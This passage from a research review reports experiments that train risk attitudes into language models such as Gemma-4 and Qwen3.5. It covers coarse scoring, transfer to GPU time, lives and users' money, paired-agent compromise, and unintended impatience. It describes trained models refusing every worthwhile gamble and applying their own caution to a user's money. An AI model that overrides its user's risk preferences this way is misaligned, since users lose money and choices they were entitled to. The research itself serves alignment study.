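The scoring for this task was coarse. Dhoot and colleagues matched each answer to the nearest of three shares: the target's, that of a much more cautious agent, and the risk-neutral 100%. If the right share is 13%, an answer of 50% counts as correct, although it puts almost four times the right amount at risk. After DPO, Qwen3.5-9B scored 73%, but its median answer was exactly 50%, so its score is weak evidence of how cautious it was. The Qwen models trained on the description had a median of 16%, which is better evidence that they had learned the right share.

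Gemma-4-31B went wrong in the opposite direction. After training on the description, it made the cautious choice every time in the three formats with fixed options, but put nothing into the gamble in every budget question. Near the indifference point, it also turned down every gamble worth taking under the target function. The untrained model with the same description in its prompt got all of those questions right, so the training introduced the excess caution. Gemma-4-12B got about 59% of them right after training and 58% with the description in its prompt, so its errors probably began with how it interpreted the description.

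All four untrained models also answered every near-indifference question correctly, because a risk-neutral agent accepts the same gambles. A developer therefore needs questions where the user would refuse a risk, to catch a risk-neutral model, and questions where the user would take one, to catch a model that is always cautious.

### Other goods and other people's money

The benchmark also replaces the agent's own money with hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, lives saved, or a user's money. It applies the coefficient of 0.01 to each dollar, hour or life. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the target.

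| Model and training | GPU-hours | Lives saved | User's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, untrained | 19 | 16 | 23 |
| Gemma-4-12B, description | 75 | 32 | 57 |
| Gemma-4-12B, tie training | 83 | 51 | 78 |
| Gemma-4-31B, untrained | 23 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemma-4-31B, description | 81 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma-4-31B, tie training | 54 | 35 | 81 |

The test counts caution as correct in the last two columns, but a low score there isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who thinks every life matters equally has a good reason to be risk neutral about the number of lives saved. As described, the character is also cautious only with its own resources, and should follow a user's risk preferences when it handles the user's money.

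The larger model's 81% after tie training is the more worrying result for matching a user's risk preferences. The model had learned caution from gambles with its own money and applied it to the user's money, so a user willing to take risks would get a cautious agent. A written description can include where an attitude applies, which is hard to convey through examples of gambles alone.

Gemma-4-31B scored almost as low before training, so its low score afterwards doesn't prove that it learned the distinction. The description may have had no effect on how it treated other people's money. To find out, researchers would have to describe several users with different risk attitudes to the trained model and check whether its choices matched each user's attitude.

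Thornley and MacAskill suggest using incentives to get a risk-averse AI to act on the user's risk attitude instead of its own. Hedge funds structure traders' bonuses so that people who are cautious with their own money will take more risk with the fund's. Similarly, a company could pay the AI according to how well it served the user's attitude. This would work only if the AI responded to payment, which the transfer tests do not measure.

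An agent may also have to decide jointly with another agent. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, used prompts to give copies of Llama 3.3 70B cautious, neutral or bold personas. The agents chose among nine numbered locations, where higher numbers meant larger rewards but a greater chance that a predator would catch them. They played alone and then in pairs, where the midpoint of their two choices determined the outcome.

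Both partners moved towards each other, but the cautious agent moved further. When 764 people played the same game, the bold partner moved further. Cautious agents averaged 3.1 alone and bold ones 7.2, so the halfway point was about 5.1, but mixed pairs settled at 5.9. Cautious agents roughly doubled their average reward when paired with bold ones, which may be why they moved. However, the predator caught mixed pairs 42% of the time, compared with 15% for a cautious agent alone. A user who had asked for caution might not accept that extra risk for a higher reward.

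The study covers only one model, which got its risk attitudes from prompts rather than training. Still, an agent that plans a holiday with a friend's agent could drift from its user's risk attitude in the same way, and testing the agent on its own would not reveal this.

### Changes nobody asked for

Training a risk attitude can alter other preferences too. Dhoot and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions that asked them to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The table shows how often each model took the earlier reward after training with a cautious character, averaged over the twelve versions of its description, and after the same training with a bold character or one unrelated to risk.

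| Model | Untrained | Cautious description | Bold description | Unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 57% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 25% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 4% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 3% | 6% |

All four models became more impatient after training on the cautious character. On the Qwen models, some of the change probably comes from this kind of training in general, because training on the unrelated character also made them more impatient. On Gemma, the unrelated character made little difference and the bold one reduced impatience, so the cautious content seems to be responsible.

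The shape of the target curve may help explain this. With α = 0.01, $1,000 has less than 1% more utility than $500, so even slight impatience makes the smaller sum more attractive. The models may also associate caution with being easily satisfied. Thornley and MacAskill warn that training for risk aversion could bring out a timid or unambitious character.

If training an agent to avoid risk also makes it prefer spending money sooner, it could seriously harm people whose pensions it manages. Cautious savers want to avoid large losses, but they don't necessarily want to spend their money sooner. A developer who tested the agent only on choices between gambles would not notice the change.

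Other side effects were smaller. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU test, stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the untrained models', and the tendency to seek power changed only modestly.

Asking a model about itself is a poor way to check whether training has worked. Qwen3.5-9B agreed with 72% of statements expressing risk aversion after training on the best version of the description, compared with 73% before, even though its choices in the changed formats had become much more cautious. Gemma-4-31B's agreement rose from 51% to 99%, but it still chose the risky option for a user's money about as often as before training.
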